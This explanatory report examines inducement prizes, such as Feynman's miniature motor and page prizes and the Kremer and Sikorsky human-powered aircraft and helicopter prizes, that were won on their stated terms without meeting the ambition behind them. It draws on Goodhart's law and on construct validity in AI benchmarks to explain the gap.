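# Prizes won on their stated terms while the goal behind them went unmet

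## How a prize turns an ambition into criteria

An inducement prize is a reward that a sponsor announces in advance for the first or best entrant to meet stated conditions. The Nobel Prizes, by contrast, honour work that is already finished, and Windham's *A Taxonomy of Technology Prizes and Contests* (a background paper for a 1999 US National Academy of Engineering workshop) calls awards of this type recognition prizes. In 1714 the British Parliament offered an inducement prize of £20,000 for a practical way to find a ship's longitude at sea. In 1908 the German industrialist Paul Wolfskehl left money to whoever could prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and the mathematician Andrew Wiles collected it in 1997. Every US federal agency has had the power to offer inducement prizes since 2010, but the National Academies' *The Role of Inducement Prizes* (2020) says they remain rare compared with grants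 and contracts.

Prize rules usually follow one of two patterns described in the National Research Council's *Innovation Inducement Prizes at the National Science Foundation* (2007). In a first-past-the-post contest, the sponsor pays the first entrant to reach a fixed mark, and pays nobody if none does. In a best-in-class contest, the sponsor pays whoever has come closest by a set date. Winning a best-in-class contest shows only that the other entrants did worse, unless the rules add a minimum standard.

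### Why sponsors offer prizes

A sponsor who gives a grant pays for effort and has to guess beforehand who will use the money well. *Prizes for Technological Innovation* (2006), a Hamilton Project discussion paper from the Brookings Institution, argued for prizes on the grounds that they let a government set a goal without deciding who is best placed to reach it or which technical approach is most promising, and pay only if someone succeeds.

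Entrants also spend their own money, and together they often spend more than the purse. Nine teams spent a combined $400,000 trying to win the $25,000 that the hotelier Raymond Orteig offered for the first nonstop flight between New York and Paris, according to Dunn in *Should American Science Be More Like "American Idol"?*. Teams chasing the $10 million Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight spent a little over $60 million, a spokesman for its sponsor told Scientific American in *Winner Takes All*. Peter Diamandis, who founded the X Prize Foundation and so has an interest in the figure, estimates in *Using Incentive Prizes to Drive Creativity, Innovation and Breakthroughs* (2009) that teams usually spend 10 to 40 times the purse when a prize is well structured.

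That multiple is calculated from the sponsor's side, and the result looks less impressive for society as a whole. Lewis Branscomb, a professor at the University of California at San Diego, told Dunn that cutting the government's share doesn't help the nation if its economy still bears the whole expense. Some of the spending also goes to rival teams duplicating work on similar designs. There is also little evidence on how well prizes work. The National Research Council presented its own list of their strengths as hypotheses to test, and Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that later reviewed the field, found relatively little published literature on large inducement prizes. Still, even a prize that nobody wins can signal that the technology is not ready at that price, as the economist Molly Macauley argued to Congress (Macauley, in *Prepared Statement by Molly Macauley at a House Science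 Committee Hearing*).

Douglas Holtz-Eakin, then director of the Congressional Budget Office, raised a blunter reservation at the same hearing. He argued in *Prepared Statement by Douglas Holtz-Eakin at a House Science Committee Hearing* (2004) that there is "no free lunch" because a contest doesn't change a project's cost or risk, so a risky and expensive objective needs a very large prize. Orteig's $25,000 comes to a little over $260,000 in 2005 dollars. NASA's planned Crew Exploration Vehicle had an estimated development cost of over $12 billion, and a prize meant to produce it would probably have needed a purse of similar size. Few sponsors have that much money, so a sponsor with a large ambition and a modest purse has to ask for something smaller and hope that it leads to the larger goal.

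### From ambition to feat

The National Research Council distinguishes a prize's "goal" from its "objective." The goal is the social interest the prize serves, such as reducing pollution. The objective is the concrete thing the prize is for, such as a benign substitute for a polluting chemical. This report uses "ambition" for the goal, meaning the wider result the sponsor hopes to bring about, and "criteria" for the objective, meaning the checkable conditions in the rules.

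A small rocketry prize of the late 1990s shows how a sponsor turns an ambition into criteria. Two space foundations named the prize after their ambition, Cheap Access to Space. They chose a feat to represent it, the launch of a small payload by a private team without government funding. Then they set thresholds (two kilograms, 200 kilometres up), a deadline (8 November 2000) and a purse of $250,000. The conditions Windham lists include no limit on the cost of the launch, even though low cost was the goal. Only the size of the purse pushed entrants to keep costs down.

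A sponsor also has to settle who picks the winner, and how. The National Research Council prefers measurable outcomes to an expert panel's verdict because they leave less to argue about, though it concedes that this may not work where the range of possible solutions is broad. Diamandis aims for a win within three to eight years, because a faster win suggests that the task was too easy and most people lose interest after eight. He also wants a feat that is bold enough to inspire but still achievable, which is why the X Prize asked for a flight to the edge of space and not into orbit, a task he reckons is 50 times harder in energy terms. Keeping a prize winnable therefore moves the required feat away from the sponsor's ambition before anyone has entered.

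Criteria also have to be narrow for more ordinary reasons. Entrants spend their own money long before they receive any from the sponsor, so they need to know exactly what will earn the payment. Judges need a verdict that the losers will accept. Holtz-Eakin warned that paying for a near miss encourages the next contestants to claim money for near misses too. He pointed to the Federal Communications Commission, where unclear rules for awarding radio spectrum had led to long and expensive legal disputes.

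Sponsors still try to leave the method open. According to the briefing paper in the House Committee on Science's *NASA Contests and Prizes* (2004), a very detailed description of what the sponsor wants would limit the ideas a contest could yield and end up much like a contract specification. Diamandis also advises sponsors to define the problem and leave the solution to the teams. This is sensible advice, but because the required result is only a stand-in for what the sponsor wants, a team free to choose its method can achieve the result without meeting the sponsor's goal.

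Widening the criteria does not solve the problem. The National Research Council considers a possible energy prize that could reward a dramatic innovation in energy supply generally, one in carbon-neutral systems, or a catalyst that turns biomass into transport fuel. A judge could test the catalyst objectively, but a prize for catalysts may not encourage more important innovations outside its scope. The general prize might lead to more significant developments, but it is hard to say what would count as winning.

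### The cheapest design that wins

The designs that meet a prize's criteria overlap with the designs that would serve the sponsor's ambition, but the two sets are not the same. The sponsor hopes for a winner that does both. An entrant gets paid for any design that meets the criteria, and so has a reason to look for the cheapest one, whether or not it serves the ambition. A win is evidence of progress toward the ambition if the winning design also serves it, but otherwise shows only that somebody could satisfy the rules.

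Suppose a charity wants drones that carry medicine to remote clinics in all weathers. It offers $1 million for the first uncrewed aircraft to carry five kilograms over 100 kilometres and land within 20 metres of a mark. Engineers can see three ways to go about it (the example and its costs are invented):

| Design | Satisfies the criteria? | Serves the ambition? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile ultralight, flown once on a windless morning | Yes | No | $200,000 |
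| Rugged drone that flies in wind and rain | Yes | Yes | $900,000 |
| Rugged drone with a 60-kilometre range and a relay station halfway | No | Yes | $500,000 |

A team that cares only about the prize money builds the ultralight, a purpose-built entry made to satisfy the criteria and of little use for anything else. The charity pays, and the clinics get nothing they can use. The relay system would have served them for little more than half the cost of the long-range drone, but it could not win because no single aircraft in it covers 100 kilometres.

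The charity can repair its rules by requiring, for example, ten flights on days that the judge picks. The ultralight would then need strengthening and a stock of spares, which would raise its cost to $1.1 million. The rugged long-range drone would become the cheapest way to win, so the winner is more likely to be the kind of aircraft the charity wants. But fewer teams can afford to try under stricter rules.

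Another fix is to lower the useful design's net cost. If the builder of the rugged drone expects to earn $800,000 by selling it afterwards, its net cost is $100,000, which makes it a better choice than the ultralight even under the original rules. Diamandis designs prizes with this in mind. He says the X Prize required a ship for three people, though one seat would have been easier, so that the winner would have a business to go into.

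A group of 24 American utility companies went further in 1992 and tied part of the prize to sales. They pooled $30 million for a refrigerator that used at least 25 percent less energy than regulations required, and paid some of it out for each one sold. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Conclusions and Recommendations*, this narrowed the field to large manufacturers that already had distribution in place. Whirlpool won, and made and sold the refrigerator, but then energy prices fell, no large market appeared, and the company dropped the model. Windham reads this history as a warning that even a well-designed prize depends on demand.

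Sometimes a sponsor bets that no one can meet the criteria without advancing its goal. In 1999 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, offered $50,000 for the first known prime number with a million digits, and more for longer ones. It hoped to encourage people to tackle large problems by pooling their computers over the internet. On Windham's account, the prize suited that goal because many linked personal computers could find such a prime, while no single supercomputer was likely to do so soon. The bet depended on pooling being the easier route, so a much faster supercomputer would have undermined it.

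"Cheapest" is only approximately right for real contests. Entrants don't know the costs in advance, and a race rewards speed as well as thrift. Some people also compete for fame or love of the problem, and may build something useful even when there is an easier way to win. An observer can find out whether they did by examining the winning machine, but not from the award alone.

### Goodhart's law and construct validity

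Economists and computer scientists know a general form of this problem as Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) illustrates the law with colonial Hanoi, where the authorities paid a bounty on rat tails and rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. The tail was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises four mechanisms behind the law. The one nearest to prizes is adversarial, in which other people game the proxy to serve their own aims. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an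 application to value alignment*, proved that whether the law holds depends on the gap between measure and goal, and in particular on how common very large gaps are. Where they are common enough, pushing the measure ever higher can become useless for the goal or even harm it. The proof does not carry over directly to first-past-the-post prizes, which fix the measure at a threshold that entrants try to reach with as little money and effort as possible. A similar practical question still applies, which is how far winning can diverge from usefulness among the designs entrants could feasibly build.

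Psychologists met the same difficulty when they tried to test for things nobody can observe directly, such as personality. They call the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure its construct validity. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) applied this concept to benchmarks, the standard sets of scored tasks on which developers compare AI models. They reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that 53.4 percent offered some evidence of construct validity. One way to check construct validity is to see which tests agree with each other. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that one supposed test of social bias ranked the models more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests, so it may well be measuring reasoning. We can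 also ask whether a prize's criteria measure the ambition behind it, but a sponsor who gives one prize, once, has no second test to compare it with.

### Whose account of the ambition counts

Applying this to a real prize requires knowing its ambition, and people describe ambitions differently once they know the result. The safest rule is to take the ambition from what the sponsor said before the award date, the day an entrant met the criteria. In July 2004, less than three months before the X Prize award, its founder, Peter Diamandis, assured Congress that there was "little doubt" of a large market of people willing to pay to fly into space (Diamandis (2004), in *Prepared Statement by Peter Diamandis at a House Science Committee Hearing*), and the House Committee on Science described his foundation as dedicated to promoting a space-tourism industry. Five years after the win, Diamandis named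 changing what the public believes possible as a principal focus of an X Prize. A single televised flight can do that much faster than an industry can be built, but the earlier record supports the industry as the ambition.

The rule also prevents critics from holding a sponsor to a wish that someone else attached to the prize years later. It makes delay measurable too. The lag is the time from the award date to the ambition date, which is the day, if it ever comes, when the wider result is in ordinary use. If a sponsor left no statement from before the award, the ambition has to be inferred from the prize's rules, which weakens any judgement about whether the prize achieved it.

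## Feynman's tiny motor, built with existing tools

On 29 December 1959 Richard Feynman, a theoretical physicist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), gave an after-dinner lecture to the American Physical Society about making things very small. At the end he offered two $1,000 prizes. One was for the first working electric motor to fit inside a cube 1/64 of an inch (0.4 millimetres) on a side. The other was for the first person to shrink a book page to 1/25,000 of its linear size and keep it readable under an electron microscope. An engineer with a watchmaker's lathe won the motor prize within eleven months. A graduate student won the page prize in 1985, using a beam of electrons.

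### The new way of making things

Caltech's magazine printed the lecture as *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (1960). Feynman thought people had done very little to control matter on a small scale and could do an enormous amount. When he brought it up, people told him about electric motors the size of a little fingernail, or a device that could write the Lord's Prayer on the head of a pin. He thought these were primitive first steps. He wanted computers with wires 10 to 100 atoms thick, and he saw nothing in the laws of physics to stop people from eventually arranging single atoms.

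That would take new ways of making things, and he suggested one that he admitted was weird. Workers in atomic energy plants handled radioactive material with mechanical "slave hands" that copied the movements of a set of levers. Feynman proposed building quarter-size hands, using them to make quarter-size lathes and tools, and using those to make hands at one-sixteenth size. Six rounds would give a lathe about 4,000 times smaller than an ordinary one. If every set of hands made ten more, the process could end with a billion tiny factories working in parallel. He said the program would be long and difficult, partly because the machinist would have to improve the precision of the tools at each stage before starting the next.

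Feynman was more worried about the wording of the motor prize than about its size limit. He said he would offer it if he could avoid "a mess of arguments about definitions." The motor had to rotate and be controllable from outside, and its lead-in wires didn't count toward its size. He set no conditions on how to make it. He didn't say in the lecture that the motor should require a new technique, although the passage on shrinking hands makes it reasonable to guess that he wanted one.

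### McLellan's motor

Over the following months, inventors kept turning up at Feynman's laboratory with motors that were far too big. When William McLellan, an engineer at a Pasadena company called Electro-Optical Systems, arrived in November 1960 with a large grocery carton, Feynman assumed he had brought another one, until McLellan took a microscope out of the carton. According to Engineering and Science (1960), the Caltech magazine, his motor had 13 parts and weighed 250 micrograms. He had built it over two and a half months of lunch hours, using a microscope, a watchmaker's lathe and a toothpick. Time also lists a miniature drill press and gives the motor's width as 15 thousandths of an inch, about 4 percent under the limit.

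McLellan's motor was synchronous, a standard type. Its coils carry alternating currents timed so that their combined magnetic field rotates, and the rotor, which acts as a magnet, turns in step with the field. A newspaper clipping from the time, which Joseph Reader of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology sent to the magazine Physics Today three decades later, describes four coils with 21 turns of wire each, a tiny rotor and a quartz bearing. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reports that the motor ran at 2,000 revolutions per minute, so the field must have rotated about 33 times a second. The rules let the builder control the motor from outside, so McLellan had to miniaturise only the motor and not the equipment that supplied the currents.

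McLellan could build the motor with existing tools because its design was familiar and its parts could be made by hand. Time pointed out that motors weighing thousands of pounds ran on the same principle. The rotor's shaft was 90 micrometres thick, somewhat thicker than a human hair, and although the wire was finer, a patient person with a microscope could wind it. But very few people could have done the work, because Feynman had set the size limit close to the edge of what hand work could achieve. Hackaday's *Building The Feynman Motor That Fits Through A Sewing Needle's Eye* describes an engineer's attempt to copy the motor by hand more than sixty years later, which mostly failed despite modern optics and materials.

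McLellan built the motor for the challenge and hadn't counted on the money. The Pasadena Museum of History, which now owns the original, says the motor has no effective use. Verlaque reports in *World's Smallest Motor* that McLellan suggested it could drive the merry-go-round in a flea circus.

### How disappointed Feynman was

Feynman at first told McLellan that there was no money, because he had never got round to setting up the prize. His conscience bothered him that night, and he sent a cheque. The Caltech magazine described Feynman as "elated." Time wrote that he "professed to be delighted" and quoted a joke from the letter he sent with the cheque. He warned McLellan not to start writing small, because he had married and bought a house and didn't intend to pay the other prize.

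In the same letter, dated 15 November 1960, Feynman wrote that he was "only slightly disappointed that no major new technique needed to be developed," a sentence *Time* did not quote. He had been sure that the motor was too small for anyone to make directly, "but you did. Congratulations!" His daughter Michelle published the full text in *Perfectly Reasonable Deviations from the Beaten Track* (2005), a collection of his correspondence. Feynman was slightly disappointed at the time, but he said so in only one sentence of a warm letter. Later accounts that call him disappointed, without qualification, overstate it.

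Feynman's letter is also the best evidence of the motor prize's purpose. He wrote it three days after seeing the motor, so it is less reliable than a statement from before the award would be. But he was admitting a misjudgement, and what he wrote is consistent with the lecture.

Feynman explained in the letter that he had put off making the prize official because he was afraid someone would show him a drop of mercury pulsing in a magnetic field and call it a motor, and he wanted an organisation to act as judge. These precautions would not have changed the outcome, since McLellan's machine was a motor by any definition and Feynman told him it was exactly what he had had in mind. The mistake was setting the size limit too high. A limit several times smaller would probably have ruled out hand work, but Feynman had no good way of knowing what limit would do that until somebody tested it.

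### Newman's page

Feynman based the limit for the page on his calculation that all 24 volumes of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would fit on the head of a pin 1/16 of an inch across if they were shrunk 25,000 times in each direction. The smallest printed dot that the eye can make out would then be about 8 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) across, or 32 atoms of an ordinary metal. That left enough atoms to form a dot, so physics allowed it. He said that no standard technique existed for writing so small, and suggested running the lenses of an electron microscope in reverse to focus a beam onto a tiny spot and write with it.

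Tom Newman, a graduate student in electrical engineering at Stanford University, won with a method of this kind. His laboratory worked on electron-beam lithography, in which a computer steers a narrow beam of electrons across a sensitive coating to draw a pattern. Newman and his adviser, Fabian Pease, used it to write the first page of *A Tale of Two Cities*, as Kornei (2016) explains in *The Beginning of Nanotechnology at the 1959 APS Meeting*. The electrons broke bonds in the molecules of a thin layer of plastic, and a developer solution then dissolved the areas they had hit. The finished page was so hard to find under the microscope that Newman began bringing a map.

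*Tiny Tale Gets Grand* (Engineering and Science, 1986) gives the page as 5.9 micrometres on a side. Enlarged 25,000 times, it would be just under 15 centimetres wide, about the width of a book page. Newman built the text from a grid of 512 by 512 dots, so each dot was about 11.5 nanometres across. According to Pease's *Feynman's incentive prizes* (2011), the lines of the letters were 25 nanometres wide, or roughly two dots.

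| | Motor | Page |
|---|---|---|
| Size required | Cube 0.4 mm on a side | About 0.006 mm across, for a page 15 cm wide |
| Linear reduction from the ordinary object | Not specified | 25,000 times |
| Linear reduction from the smallest examples Feynman mentioned (rough estimate) | 25 times | 400 times |
| A fine detail of the winning entry | Shaft 90,000 nm thick | Lines 25 nm wide |
| Time until someone won | Under 11 months | Nearly 26 years |

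The figure of 25,000 starts from an ordinary printed page, while the natural starting point for the motor is the smallest one already on sale, so the two reductions are not directly comparable. If a fingernail-size motor was about a centimetre across, McLellan had to shrink it 25 times in each direction, or about 16,000 times in volume. Feynman's slave hands would have passed that size between their second and third rounds, so the prize required less than half of the reduction he had described.

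The device that wrote the Lord's Prayer on a pinhead is a fairer starting point for the page. The prayer has about 70 words. If it filled the pinhead and Newman's page had about 200 words, his words were roughly 400 times smaller in each direction. By this crude estimate, the second task was well beyond the first. Feynman noted in his letter to Newman that the whole page was only about ten wavelengths of light across. Nobody could read letters that small through an ordinary microscope or shape them with a lathe and a toothpick.

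But the 26-year wait makes the difference in difficulty look larger than it was. Researchers in Germany used an electron beam for fine writing only a few months after the lecture. Feynman told Newman that other people had apparently made marks as small or smaller, but that none had tried to print a whole page. Feynman had also tried to discourage people. Time had printed his refusal to pay, and the Caltech magazine had jokingly asked inventors to work slowly.

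Newman, too, used equipment that his laboratory already had. He worked out the approach in a couple of days while Pease was away at a conference, then worked hard for about a month to make the text legible. But this was a new kind of equipment, for electron-beam lithography, which Newman's doctoral research, paid for by the US Army, aimed to make fast enough for producing computer chips. Winning the page prize, unlike the motor prize, required a way of making things at the scale Feynman had talked about.

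### What the prizes did for nanotechnology

Kornei writes that Feynman's lecture is widely accepted as the spur to nanotechnology, the making and handling of structures measured in nanometres. Kornei also notes that the Nobel committee praised the lecture as visionary when it gave the 2016 chemistry prize for motors made of molecules.

In *Reading Feynman Into Nanotechnology*, Toumey (2008) looked for signs that Feynman's lecture had influenced the field and found few. Scientific papers cited the lecture three times in the 1960s and four times in the 1970s, and it didn't reach ten citations in a year until 1992, though Toumey warns that the indexes miss some references. He also wrote to scientists behind the field's main tools. Heinrich Rohrer, who invented the scanning tunnelling microscope with Gerd Binnig, replied that the lecture had influenced their work "not whatsoever" and credited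 the progress in miniaturisation to the needs of the data-processing industry. Don Eigler, who used such a microscope to move individual xenon atoms into place, had read the lecture years earlier but said it hadn't affected the technical side of his work. Some of the other scientists thought that Feynman had made the field more attractive or respectable.

All of this concerns the lecture, and the prizes are a small part of it. But Toumey names Newman's page as an experiment that the lecture directly inspired. Ken Polasko, another student in the laboratory, had read the old article and suggested trying for the prize. The work led to a paper published in 1987. Pease called the page an excellent technological exercise. The page prize therefore gave nanotechnology a good demonstration of a technique that chip researchers were already developing.

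Verlaque calls the motor a pioneer of nanotechnology, but its parts were thousands of times too large to count as nanotechnology, and hand assembly offered no way to make smaller ones. The motor did have one practical use. Joseph Reader was trying to get his machine shop to make a small piece of equipment when he saw a clipping about the motor, and he showed the clipping to the head of the shop as proof that the job could be done.

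In a 1983 lecture that Toumey quotes, Feynman said that people could now store a lot of information in a small space, as he had predicted, although nobody had yet won the page prize. He reported "no progress" on very small machines, 23 years after paying McLellan for one. He now doubted that the shrinking hands were a sensible technique, but thought that existing technology could make thousands of tiny motors at a time.

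Groups at Berkeley and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built working silicon micromotors in the late 1980s, using the chip industry's lithographic methods. By 1990 such motors had rotors 100 micrometres across, a quarter of the width of McLellan's cube. Freitas and Merkle report that customers could buy microscopic mechanical devices in mass quantities by the late 1990s. If that counts as meeting the goal for small machines, it happened nearly forty years after McLellan won the prize.

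## Human-powered aircraft built only to win

McLellan won Feynman's motor prize because a motor within the size limit could still be made by hand. In 1977, the American engineer Paul MacCready won the first big prize for human-powered flight by designing an aircraft around the rules and accepting that it would be useless for anything else. A Canadian team won the equivalent prize for helicopters in the same way in 2013.

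### The figure of eight

The British industrialist Henry Kremer offered a £5,000 prize in 1959, which later grew to £50,000. The rules, set by the Royal Aeronautical Society, required an aircraft powered only by its pilot to fly a figure of eight around two pylons half a mile (800 metres) apart, and to be at least 10 feet (3 metres) up when it crossed the start and finish line.

MacCready thought the rules were ingenious, as he explained in *Human-Powered Flight* (1998), a lecture he shared with the aircraft designer John Langford. The figure of eight forced the pilot to turn both left and right. The height requirement ruled out a machine that could only skim the ground, where a wing needs less power. The distance was too long to cover in a sprinter's burst of one and a half horsepower, so the aircraft had to fly on the one-third to one-half horsepower that an athlete can sustain.

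The evidence for Kremer's own hopes is thin and second-hand. MacCready told the Academy of Achievement that Kremer made the offer over a three-martini lunch, after hearing that a group of enthusiasts was making no progress. Kremer was keen on physical fitness, but MacCready doubted that he had thought about the prize for long. *Man-Powered Flight*, a 1965 newspaper article on Papers Past, reports the Society's more definite view that such flight would be "truly achieved" only when a machine completed the course.

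British teams were soon flying. *SUHPA effort to mark 50th anniversary of world’s first human-powered flight* (University of Southampton, 2011) reports that Southampton students flew their aircraft, SUMPAC, more than 650 metres on 9 November 1961. *Graduates’ and Students’ Section* (Aeronautical Journal, 1969) reports that by the end of the decade five single-seat designs had taken off unaided and some flights had exceeded half a mile. But nobody could combine the distance with the turns. The aircraft were elegant and complicated, with many closely spaced ribs to keep the wing smooth, and MacCready said that a crash could ground one for about six months. Their builders therefore got little practice at the hardest part of the course.

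### Why the Condor won

MacCready had guaranteed a $100,000 bank loan for a company that failed. He became interested in human-powered flight when he noticed that the £50,000 prize was worth about the same amount. On holiday in the summer of 1976, while comparing the flight of birds and hang gliders, he realised that an aircraft could fly on very little power if he made it much larger without adding weight. In *Gossamer Condor* (1978), Jack Lambie, who built much of the structure, recalls MacCready's first estimate that a hang glider needed three horsepower, but one of the same weight with a 90-foot span would need only 0.3.

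In level flight, the power an aircraft needs is its drag multiplied by its speed. Drag has two main parts, so a standard formula for the pilot's power P has two terms:

P = (1/η) × [ W² / (½ρVπb²) + ½ρV³SC ]

Here W is the weight, V the speed, b the wingspan, S the wing area and ρ the air density. C measures how much drag the shape creates, excluding the drag from producing lift, and η is the fraction of the pilot's power that the propeller turns into thrust.

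The first term is the power needed to stay up. A wing supports an aircraft by pushing air downwards, and a long wing can push a lot of air gently, which takes less power than pushing a little air hard. The second term is the power needed to overcome friction and drag wires and a pilot through the air. It grows with the cube of speed, so flying slowly greatly reduces it. But flying slowly also raises the first term, and only a long span and a low weight can bring that back down. For a fixed shape flying at its best speed, the total power is proportional to weight^1.5 divided by span, according to *Aerodynamics of Flight at Speeds Under 5m/s* (Lissaman, Jex and MacCready, 1979).

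An aircraft can fly slowly only if its wing carries little weight per square metre. MacCready's Gossamer Condor had a 96-foot (29-metre) span and a mass of 95 kilograms with the pilot aboard. AeroVFR's *Il y a 45 ans le Gossamer Condor de MacCready* (2022) gives its wing loading as 1.35 kilograms per square metre and its average speed as 17 kilometres per hour (4.7 metres per second). Putting the mass, span and speed into the first term gives about 110 watts for staying up. Lambie puts the pilot's output at 0.35 horsepower, or 260 watts. If the propeller was 75 percent efficient, as the team estimated, 195 watts reached the air, leaving about 85 watts for all other drag.

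The same formula shows roughly what happens when the design changes:

| Aircraft | Power to stay up | Power for other drag | Power at the pedals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condor as flown | 110 W | 85 W | 260 W |
| Half the span, same wing area | 450 W | 85 W | 710 W |
| Airframe twice as heavy | 200 W | 85 W | 380 W |
| Condor at 27 km/h (17 mph) | 70 W | 350 W | 560 W |

MacCready's range for sustained effort is a third to half a horsepower, or about 250 to 370 watts, and only the Condor as flown is comfortably inside it. Earlier designers had tried to reduce the power needed by using a very efficient wing, and Lambie says that previous analyses called for a lift-to-drag ratio of at least 30. The figures above imply a ratio of about 22 for the Condor. Lambie gives about 10, but that would have taken nearly 600 watts at the pedals, so his ratio and his figure for the pilot's power can't both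 be right.

Few of the drawbacks of a big, slow, flimsy aircraft mattered under Kremer's rules. When Lambie asked how anything so large could weigh so little, MacCready answered that it didn't need much strength, because 10 feet wasn't far to fall. The team could also choose its weather. It flew the Condor straight into winds of up to 3.5 metres per second but didn't try to turn in winds above about 2, and on the ground a crosswind of 1.5 could damage the aircraft. James Burke, a team member, wrote in a 1980 case study reprinted in SoarTech (1987) that the Condor had "but one purpose" and was plainly impractical for any other. It needed an immense hangar, and a moderate gust would probably have destroyed it.

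The light structure was also quick to repair, which may have mattered as much as the low power it needed. When an aluminium tube broke, the team could tape a broom handle in its place and fly again in five minutes. They made hundreds of flights, crashed many times, and so learned why the aircraft wouldn't turn. The huge wing had to move about 600 pounds (270 kilograms) of air along with it, by Lambie's account, while the aircraft and pilot together weighed only 220 pounds. Ordinary controls near the wingtips were too weak to roll that much mass. MacCready pushed a small model through a swimming pool, where the dense water exaggerated the effect, and felt which movements were easy. In the final design, the pilot tilted a small wing at the front to pull the nose round. The pilot also twisted the main wing so that the side on the inside of the turn met the air at a steeper angle, which is the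 opposite of what pilots of ordinary aircraft do.

On 23 August 1977, Bryan Allen pedalled the Condor round the course at Shafter, California, in 6 minutes 22.5 seconds, with a wind of less than two knots. MacCready had been working for one year on the prize, which had been open for about 18 years.

Kremer then offered £100,000 for a flight across the English Channel, which MacCready says he expected to take another 18 years. Allen made the crossing in the Gossamer Albatross on 12 June 1979, in 2 hours 49 minutes. The new aircraft had carbon-fibre tubes and a more accurately shaped wing, and needed roughly 20 percent less power, but MacCready said it contained no new aerodynamic ideas. Unlike the figure of eight, the crossing required the team to make the aircraft portable, plan for a rescue at sea and navigate around shipping. The aircraft still needed a fleet of escort boats and a calm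 morning, and Allen only just made it when turbulence and a headwind arose.

### A helicopter for one minute

The American Helicopter Society, now the Vertical Flight Society, announced a prize for a human-powered helicopter in 1980. AIN's *Third Largest Monetary Prize Aviation History Awarded* (2013) says that the prize began at $10,000 and that the manufacturer Sikorsky raised it to $250,000 in 2009. The machine had to hover for one minute and, at some point in that minute, lift its lowest part more than 3 metres off the ground. The rules, in AHS International's *Human Powered Helicopter Regulations*, required nearly still air, banned stored energy and allowed up to four people to steady the machine at take-off and landing. A reference point on a part that didn't rotate had to stay within a 10-metre square, but the rules set no limit on the machine's size, so a helicopter much wider than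 10 metres could qualify.

Atlas, built by the Toronto company AeroVelo, won the prize. It measured 154 feet (47 metres) across its rotor tips but weighed only 122 pounds (55 kilograms) without its pilot. Nancy Shute compared it to a "gigantic ceiling fan" in *The Dream of Human-Powered Flight Takes Off* (2013). On 13 June 2013 Todd Reichert pedalled it for 64 seconds in an indoor soccer centre and reached a height of 3.3 metres, according to AeroVelo's *Atlas Helicopter*.

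The rotors had to be enormous for much the same reason as the Condor's wing. A helicopter hovers by driving air downwards, and the least power that a perfect rotor needs in open air is

P = W^1.5 / √(2ρA)

where A is the area the rotors sweep. Atlas had four rotors, each about 20 metres across. With a 75-kilogram pilot, the formula gives about 830 watts, and real rotors need more. AIN reports that Atlas needed an average of only 700 watts. It could manage on less than the theoretical minimum because the minimum assumes open air, and Atlas was flying in ground effect. Close to the floor, the ground gets in the way of the air streaming down from a rotor, and the rotor needs less power to produce the same lift. The benefit fades as the rotor climbs, and has mostly gone at a height of about one rotor diameter. Three metres is a small fraction of 20, so Atlas kept much of the benefit even at the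 top of its flight. The rules also required that height only for a moment, and a pilot could spend the rest of the minute lower down.

A better Atlas would not grow into a useful helicopter. Once it climbed clear of the ground, it would lose the ground effect that does most to reduce the power it needs. Larger rotors could compensate, but they would be heavier and harder to keep rigid. Even near the floor, flying takes 700 watts, about twice what an athlete can sustain, so a flight can't last much longer than the prize required. A helicopter with an engine has enough power to fly without rotors this large.

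### The feat or the sport

If the goal was the flight itself, both prizes achieved it as soon as they were won. The Society's 1965 definition, written before the award, supports that reading for the figure-of-eight prize. Some outsiders expected more. The Geophysical Institute's *Human Powered Flight*, written between the Condor's flight and the Channel crossing, predicted a new hobby, but neither Kremer nor the Society had promised one.

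The helicopter is a less certain case because the clearest statements of purpose came after the win. Mike Hirschberg, the society's director, said in *AHS Remarks on Presenting the Prize* (2013) that several studies had shown the task to be impossible. The Vertical Flight Society's *Human Powered Helicopter* describes how the challenge pushed students into unexplored areas of physics and design and led them to build machines that were "impossibly large, and impossibly light." The rules fit this account, since they contain nothing that would make a helicopter practical.

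The Royal Aeronautical Society did adopt a wider ambition after Allen crossed the Channel. According to *The Kremer World Speed Competition*, the society's human-powered flight committee concluded that such flight was still impractical, depended on freak calm weather and needed aircraft of "monstrous size." The committee hoped to start a sport and bring flying closer to ordinary people. In May 1983 it announced £20,000 for the first aircraft to fly a course of about a mile in under three minutes, and £5,000 for each later improvement of at least 5 percent. Speed was a sensible proxy for usefulness, because a faster aircraft generally has a smaller wing and can cope with more wind.

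Aircraft soon became much faster and far more compact. Monarch B, built by Langford's team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), won in May 1984 with a time just under 175 seconds, and the German aircraft Musculair II cut the record to 122 seconds in October 1985. *The Kremer World Speed Competition* concludes that the contest met all its aims, but its evidence on weather is weak. Langford's team checked the forecast at 3:30 in the morning and didn't attempt the course in winds above about one mile per hour. All five prizes went to three teams, and the Society closed the competition in 1986.

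The criteria for two later Kremer prizes tested usefulness more directly. The £100,000 Sporting Aircraft prize requires two laps of a 1,500-metre triangle, five metres up, at no less than 17 miles per hour (University of Southampton, 2011). At that speed the Condor would have needed about 560 watts. AVweb's *New Human-Powered Aircraft Challenge* adds that the aircraft must travel on a trailer and be ready to fly within 30 minutes. The £50,000 Marathon prize is for flying 26 miles in under an hour. As of January 2026, *Competitions for Human-Powered Flight* still listed both prizes and a seaplane prize, and named no winner for any of them. The organisers of a separate Channel race had cancelled it after five years, with few entries and no aircraft ready, and decided to spend the money on helping people build new aircraft.

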